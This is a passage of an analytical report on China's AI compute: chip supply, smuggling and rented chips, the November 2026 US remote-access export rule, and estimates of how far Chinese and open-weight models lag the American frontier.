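- 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory that is mostly foreign, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 use high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to start 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. More memory would help Huawei a great deal, but Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone it could make only about a million H100e a year by 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. That falls to 11 times by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips do nine times as much computing per gigabyte as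 Huawei's, up from 2.7 times.

These projections depend on guesses about Chinese factories that publish little. In an optimistic projection for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, which assumes 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. That would be a huge increase for Chinese developers, though it is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

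Domestic supply appears to fall short of what Chinese companies want to buy. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the Ascend 910C had sold out by August 2026 and that Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace the H200. Cottier (2026) reports in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's Ascend-based data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

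### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's median estimate is lower, at 452,000, but each median falls well inside the other's range. By Epoch AI's estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power inside China.

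Public allegations of smuggling account for almost 300,000 H100e. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. It used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its separate estimate from reports about sellers in China was somewhat higher, at 700,000. A single case can change such estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro.

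Officials have established much less diversion than researchers estimate. The Supermicro indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted, but states specifically that $510 million worth reached China. A plea deal in another case covers 1,776 H100s. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted parties, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

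Two newer pieces of evidence suggest that the real quantity is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers this difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would be about 170,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so this is enough power for about a million H100s, and newer chips would do more computing with the same power. But the SemiAnalysis figure comes almost a year after the end of Epoch AI's estimate, so part of the difference between the two may be new smuggling.

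It is also unclear how useful these chips are for the largest training runs. Nvidia doesn't service them, and ChinaTalk found no agreement on how well other engineers can repair them.

### Chips rented in other countries

Rented chips may be China's largest source of compute, and they are the hardest to count. ChinaTalk's estimate depends heavily on a few big projects in Southeast Asia, especially a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is a limit on what is conceivable rather than a serious estimate, because it is more than half of the compute that the main American cloud companies own. IFP expects rented compute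 to grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. This seems mistaken, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the distance to the engineers makes little difference. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as a reader of the article pointed out. If the rented chips are suitable for training, they matter more than their number suggests, because many are leading chips that Chinese companies can't legally import.

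Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally lawfully rent remote access to restricted chips that somebody else owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, however, a Chinese company has needed a licence to receive restricted chips at its own foreign data centre, according to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

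### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, and that it would treat remote access more like physical shipments, which were already controlled.

Its main provision requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12 million. In H100s, that is

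12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would be almost three times the threshold, and ChinaTalk's figure of a million rented H100 equivalents would fill about 1,350 data centres at the limit. So the rule covers almost any arrangement large enough to matter for frontier training. It also counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, and it applies even if an operator starts serving Chinese customers only after the chips have arrived.

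A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, countries where the bureau sees a risk of diversion. It exempts qualifying buyers and users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor.

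The foundry provision covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Under an earlier rule, foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list or the firms can show that the chip is not restricted. The new rule gives the firms fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This could matter because foreign foundries can make denser chips than SMIC can.

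The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres. A Chinese company might rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, and ByteDance could benefit if officials read the exception broadly. The rule applies to exports and transfers, so it doesn't seem to cover data centres inside the United States that rent to Chinese firms.

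The largest uncertainty is about chips already in place. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs. Some operators may also challenge the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

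If the rule ended all large-scale renting, Chinese developers would lose about a third of their compute by ChinaTalk's figures, and a similar share of the compute IFP expects them to have in 2027. Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest that strict enforcement against both renting and smuggling, combined with ending H200 licences, would double the American advantage in 2027.

### Shares of world compute and capital spending

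At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. In a separate calculation, Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total.

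The 5 percent figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, as well as those from Chinese makers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk includes all of these, and its estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents would be about 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. The American advantage is therefore about 14 to 1 in chips that companies openly own, and closer to 5 to 1 in chips they can use. IFP estimates the advantage in training compute at 16 to 1.

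American companies also spend much more than Chinese ones. Four of them put at least $350 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, between 3.6 and 9 times the Chinese total, depending on which of Luong's two estimates for China is used. According to a headline linked in Avdeev's article, capital spending by the largest cloud companies will pass $1.5 trillion in 2027.

Chinese companies also get less training compute for their money. They paid almost $18 billion for H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $80,000 per H100 equivalent. A B300, Nvidia's more recent flagship, costs about $40,000 and has the arithmetic speed of at least two H100s, which works out to $20,000 or less per H100 equivalent. Domestic chips are better value than the H20 was, but if a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a B300 still does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips provide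 about the same memory speed per dollar.

Multiplying the smaller spending gap by that difference in value gives about 12 to 1, and multiplying the larger gives about 30 to 1. The ratio of openly owned compute is 14 to 1, which is within that range. The comparison is rough, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power, and owned compute has built up over several years. It suggests that money and chip restrictions both contribute to the gap. Their effects are hard to separate, since a Chinese cloud company that can't buy a B300 may decide not to build the data centre, which also reduces its spending.

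## How a shortage of computing power slows training

A developer with a fifth or even a fourteenth of its rivals' compute can still train a model as good as the leader's current one, but it has to wait until it gets more chips or until better methods reduce the operations needed. Export controls slow training by making that wait longer.

### From operations to capability

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

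Models improve fairly predictably as developers add parameters and training tokens, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws, but each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. The best results come from increasing parameters and tokens together, so ten times the compute allows about three times as many of each. With 1/33 of the compute, a developer has to train a model about a sixth of the size on about a sixth of the text.

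The run that produces a released model also accounts for a small part of a lab's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that such runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of $216 million at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

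A shortage of compute means smaller final runs and fewer experiments. By December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A lab without that much capacity can't try an idea at close to full size before committing to it, so it has to guess from small tests.

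### The largest American and Chinese runs

In Luong's comparison for 2025, Grok 4's training run was 33 times as large as Qwen3-Max's. Grok 4's run, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, was still the largest known in September 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Several Chinese developers publish enough information to apply the rule of thumb. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the figures for Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives those for DeepSeek's latest large model. For Kimi K3, the parameters come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, and the table assumes the same token count as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

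| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Size of Grok 4's run relative to this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 150 times |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 170 times |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | about 70 billion (implied) | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 33 times |
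| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 52 times |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 24 times |

If Moonshot trained K3 on only as many tokens as K2, the run took about 10²⁵ operations, half the figure in the table. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, doesn't change the comparison much. According to *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese test of financial knowledge, Moonshot made it by giving K3 further post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training) without changing the model's size.

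None of these runs comes near 10²⁶ operations. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that level was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The comparison with Grok 4 is not exact, because the rule of thumb covers only pre-training, and xAI put about as much compute into reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as into pre-training. If the estimate for Grok 4 includes both, its pre-training alone used about 17 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max's.

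The American side is harder to update because the leading labs now disclose very little. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would be about 60 times the table's figure for Kimi K3. The ratio in 2026 could be anywhere from about 25 to 60 or more, so it is hard to tell whether it has grown since 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concluded that the gap in training compute had grown, but not dramatically.

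China has enough chips for a much larger run than any in the table. Huawei's Horinger data centre holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At 25 percent of peak speed, near the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on H800s, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, ten times as many as Qwen3-Max took. But these are Ascend chips, on which DeepSeek failed to complete a training run, and Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years (*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). The usable compute is also divided among many companies, which need some of it for experiments and serving users.

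### A simple model of the lag

The lag is the time a follower takes to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the follower has 1/r of the leader's compute. Both increase their compute by a factor k each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor g each year. More compute and better methods multiply each other, so what a lab can achieve grows as if its compute were rising by a factor kg a year. The follower catches up with the leader's present level after L years, when that growth has made up for the gap:

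(kg)^L = r, so L = ln r / ln(kg)

Epoch AI puts k at about 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives 5. For g, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. With these values, the product kg is 15, or 12 if k is 4.

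| Compute gap (r) | Lag if kg = 12 | Lag if kg = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 months | 7 months |
| 7 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 16 | 13 months | 12 months |
| 33 | 17 months | 15 months |

ChinaTalk puts the gap at 5 for all usable chips, IFP puts it at 16 for training compute, and Luong's pair of models gives a figure of 33.

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap in compute, doubling any gap adds only about three months. If the November rule on remote access took away a third of Chinese compute, the lag would grow by about two months. The formula also gives a rough estimate of the lag the controls cause through prices. Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, and a 3.4-fold gap corresponds to a lag of a little over five months. The true effect could be larger, since the controls may also reduce Chinese spending.

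The formula assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the follower's annual growth factor were half the leader's, r would double every year, and the follower would fall about three months further behind each year. Something like this may be starting, since IFP expects Chinese compute to grow about 1.9-fold in 2027, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

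When the leader and follower grow at different rates, the lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The backward lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is longer if the follower is growing more slowly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 is about five months behind on the backward measure, but expects Moonshot to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between eight and nine months after that model's release.

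The value of g is the weakest part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that better methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. An earlier estimate of the total saving over a decade was 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. At around 10¹⁵ operations, a tiny run by current standards, the measured saving was only about eightfold. Most of the gain also came from two changes, the move to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between parameters and data, so methods improved less smoothly than a yearly rate implies.

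If this pattern continues, new methods will help the leader more than the follower, and the true lag will be longer than the formula predicts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers progress from test scores, had too few suitable models to check for the pattern. The correction is probably modest, since American and Chinese training runs are far closer in size than the runs in which the pattern appeared.

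### Why measured lags are shorter

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and scaling01 puts Kimi K3 between one and five months behind, depending on the index. The model predicts a 15-month lag from a 33-fold gap in computing power. A seven-month lag would correspond to a roughly fivefold gap, and a five-month lag to a roughly threefold one. So either Chinese labs get roughly 7 to 11 times as much from each operation as the model assumes, or the model's inputs are wrong.

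A gap of 5 happens to match ChinaTalk's ratio for usable chips, but the match means little because that ratio covers whole countries and includes chips used to run models for users.

Some of the discrepancy comes from the choice of Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so the compute behind them overstates what a better-run American lab would have needed. Epoch AI's comparison of two early reasoning models gives a smaller gap. It estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and, very speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. That tenfold gap implies a lag of about ten months. But DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and R1 came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks, so a discrepancy remains.

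#### Sparse models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. If it had used all of them, pre-training would have taken about 31 times as much compute. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, plus two that it always uses.

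This doesn't make K2 as good as an ordinary model with a trillion parameters. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that using one parameter in 30 is worth about six times the compute, and using one in eight about three times. American labs use the technique too. If the same forum writer is right that Mythos 5 uses about one parameter in eight, the Chinese labs' greater sparsity gives them the equivalent of about twice the compute, which is worth three months.

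#### Published methods and concentrated compute

Chinese labs learn a great deal from each other's reports. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces the way Moonshot's K3 compresses its working memory to DeepSeek-V2, and describes K3's method of spreading work evenly among experts as an improvement on DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek in turn trained V4 with the optimiser Muon (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters), which Moonshot had already modified for K2.

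The lag model assumes that the follower has the leader's methods at the same time as the leader, so copying can't explain why the real lag is shorter than the model predicts. Any delay in copying makes the lag longer. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and that American labs can copy Chinese ones just as easily.

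A lab that is short of compute can also concentrate it on a few runs. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones but can put more of it into training, because AI adoption in China started later. Denain and Wu's figures offer some support for this. OpenAI's research compute cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's, but its final runs cost only about 15 times as much. Compared with Z.ai, OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute and 18 times as much on final runs.

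Concentrating compute on final training runs may help explain why the gap in final runs is smaller than the gap in budgets, but it can't also explain why the lag is short for a given gap in final runs. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without their training runs, the share falls to about 12 percent, which Denain and Wu consider a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Serving users may also take a larger share of compute in future. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing K3 because it was short of capacity.

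#### Distillation from American models

Distillation lets a follower benefit from training that another developer has already done. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor d, the lag becomes ln(r/d) / ln(kg), and a fourfold cut shortens the lag by about six months.

The best public evidence on the size of d comes from DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.3 percent for R1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 49.1 percent compared with R1's 71.5. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for these scores several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. These two estimates are too far apart for either to be a good guide to general ability.

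Broader comparisons suggest that distillation saves less compute. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold but probably doesn't close a tenfold one. Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller, and a student may do better on benchmarks than in general use. Developers also still need to do their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of tasks.

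How much Chinese labs rely on distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks these exchanges could have contained as many as 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion are enough to distil R1, so the volume could make a real difference. Yet by Anthropic's account MiniMax collected more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did, and Moonshot later released the strongest Chinese model of July 2026.

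The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a long review on LessWrong, judges that distillation from Claude clearly explains part of the model's quality, but nowhere near all of it. It cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pre-training is about eight months behind the frontier, and considers its post-training closer. This would be expected if distillation helps mostly with post-training, but a lab that was simply good at post-training would show the same pattern. scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration in progress, and found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on one index since about August to October 2025. But catching up is easier than leading even without distillation, and scaling01 doesn't consider the estimate good.

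A mention of distillation in a Chinese technical report can refer to a lab's own models, so it is not a sign of copying. Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3 and distilled them into one model, and DeepSeek did something similar for V4. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for instance, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

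Distillation also requires a stronger model that already exists and that its owner lets people use. A lab that depended on distillation alone would therefore never overtake the leading lab.

#### Benchmarks that flatter followers

In Moonshot's published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work (tasks that take many steps), and that none is a serious mathematics benchmark. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot also ran every test at maximum effort, which uses many more tokens than most people would pay for.

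Release dates distort the comparison as well. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American labs hold models back longer than Chinese labs do, comparing release dates understates the lag.

When developers have disclosed too little about a model, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated its training compute from its benchmark scores. Using those estimates to test whether compute predicts scores would be circular.

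If sparsity gives a twofold advantage and distillation a three- to fivefold one, they multiply to a factor of 6 to 10, close to the factor of 7 to 11 that needed explaining. That would leave little to attribute to misleading benchmarks or unusually clever Chinese methods. The match is weak evidence, though, because one of the two advantages is a forum estimate and the other is a guess. The figures do show that a 33-fold gap in training runs and a lag of five to seven months can both be real.

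### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient

People at Chinese labs often say that the shortage pushed them towards efficiency. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Luong makes the same argument about Chinese labs in general. Chan said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the labs "talk about it all the time", referring to the limits on compute.

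K3 revived the stronger claim that efficiency has made the compute advantage much less important. A week before its release, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind saw the model as a challenge to the assumption that computing power determines capability. However, the same article places K3 level with Opus 4.8 and below the best American models, so SemiAnalysis's statement was still true after the release.

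#### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

An early version of this argument appeared in November 2024. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined the code and documentation of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, then a leading open model, and found that Tencent had trained it on H20s, which were then legal to sell in China. They concluded that better software could overcome limits on hardware. Among the techniques they listed were:

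- mixture-of-experts
- doing part of the arithmetic in bfloat16, a shortened number format
- splitting the model's parameters and training state across many chips
- letting chips read each other's memory directly.

Tencent's case is weak evidence that scarcity produces new methods. Google introduced bfloat16, Microsoft wrote the software Tencent used to split the model, and Nvidia supplied the direct memory access. American labs could use all of these on better chips.

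Gupta and colleagues also describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but in 16-bit arithmetic it has about 15 percent. At 40 percent of peak speed, finishing Hunyuan-Large's 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations in 90 days would take about 1,100 H100s or 7,600 H20s. Tencent could evidently get enough H20s, so the 2023 thresholds didn't prevent a run of that size. They did make it more expensive, and the extra cost would be much harder to afford for a run a hundred times as large.

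#### The pace of improvement

Figures from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek don't show Chinese methods improving faster than everyone else's, as we would expect if scarcity made labs more inventive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announcement says that changes to the model's design, together with better data and training, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. That is no faster than the estimate for the field as a whole, which is about 3 times a year. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, a quarter less than V3, and its base version outperforms that of V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. This is clear progress over a year and a half, but we can't tell whether DeepSeek is progressing faster than American labs because they publish no comparable figures.

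Epoch AI expects labs with less compute to be slower to find new methods, if anything. They may take more risks, because they lose less when a run fails. But testing whether a method works at scale takes compute. Companies with a lot of it, mainly Google and OpenAI, developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

The shortage has probably affected which ways of saving compute Chinese labs look for. DeepSeek designed V4 to process long inputs with less computation and memory. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token that V3.2 does, and a tenth of the memory for earlier text. This saves compute when the model serves users and during reinforcement learning, when it has to generate long attempts.

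The shortage doesn't have to come from export controls, however. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on Nvidia's B200, a chip that American rules keep out of China. Its developers had only 512 of these chips for about 70 days. They calculated how much compute this gave them and chose a mixture-of-experts model that uses 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters for each token. They also adopted DeepSeek's method of compressing the model's working memory. Limited compute led them to much the same design as the chip shortage is supposed to have produced in China.

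Moonshot is pursuing scale as well as efficiency. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, its engineers argue that open models have improved quickly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but that their pre-training has barely grown, and the gap to the best closed models will widen unless this changes. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2 and more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

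## Whether the controls have slowed open-weight releases

Chinese developers have published far more open-weight models since 2022 than before, and the best of these trail the leading American models by only a few months. Signs of a slowdown are recent. In November 2026 Tencent told investors that its next model might take longer, and Z.ai did not release its next flagship model in the month it had planned. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said its major releases could become half as frequent.

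The number of releases, their lag behind the frontier and the interval between a developer's major models can change independently. A lab short of compute might publish more small models and fewer large ones, keep to its schedule with weaker models, or wait longer and release better ones.

### The number of releases

Luong took release counts from Epoch AI's database of AI models. The database listed 32 open models from Chinese organisations in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. These are running totals, so they would keep rising even if releases had slowed. Chinese developers added 305 open models over the three years and American developers added 409, so China's tenfold growth largely reflects its small starting total. Chinese open models overtook Chinese closed ones in 2023, while American closed models have always outnumbered American open ones.

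In July 2025 China's State Council Information Office gave a much higher count of 1,509 Chinese open models and said China had overtaken the United States. Luong warns that such counts depend on how trackers treat derivatives. Some trackers count every fine-tuned variant as a separate model, and Chinese developers have fine-tuned many open Western models. The derivatives on Hugging Face, more than 100,000 for Qwen alone, also include merged models and copies compressed to save memory.

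Counts like these are weak evidence about the effect of chip controls, since developers could keep publishing derivatives even if no Chinese lab could carry out another large training run.

A count of important models is more useful, although choosing them takes judgment. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, lists 18 key open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026. None of the four from 2023 is Chinese. Chinese labs made two of the four in 2024, five of the six in 2025 and all four in 2026. The US tightened its controls several times in these years, but they didn't stop Chinese labs from publishing leading open models. The Chinese share also rose partly because other developers dropped off the list. Meta made half of the listed releases in 2023 and 2024, and none after that.

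### How far open-weight models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a single index of general ability. Raschka defines an open-weight model's lag at release as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
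|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Each of the three Chinese models is closer to the frontier than the one before, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights on November 4, so the model was less than 64 days behind when customers first got it.

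After release, a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag at release. If a new open leader appears every T months, and each is L months behind when it comes out, then

average lag = L + T/2

With K3's 95 days and a new leader every two months, the average would be about four months.

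Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months, using a different method and its own index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

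That is a lenient test, since a model that is probably a little worse can still pass it. If Epoch AI had required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag would have been six months. For example, the best estimate for Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, was 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But its plausible range was 148 to 159, so on the lenient test it could also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro.

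Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its estimate is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to improve public scores. Leading American labs also hold back some of their best models. Raschka makes the same point about models that labs have used only privately.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of the tasks that models can do. Its data come from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla, which develops and promotes open-source software, fitted trends to METR's figures and found a lag of 4.4 months. Task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months on this fit, so 4.4 months is worth a factor of

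2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open one can manage tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla also estimates that task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If the open and closed trends both continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That is hard to believe, because open-model developers learn so much from closed models. It is safer to interpret the faster doubling as catching up than as a permanent difference.

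#### Specialised and private tests

Open-weight models usually lag further behind closed ones on specialised tests, especially in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did as well as one released five months earlier.

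AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. AISI also made little effort to get the open models to perform their best, so it may have slightly underrated them.

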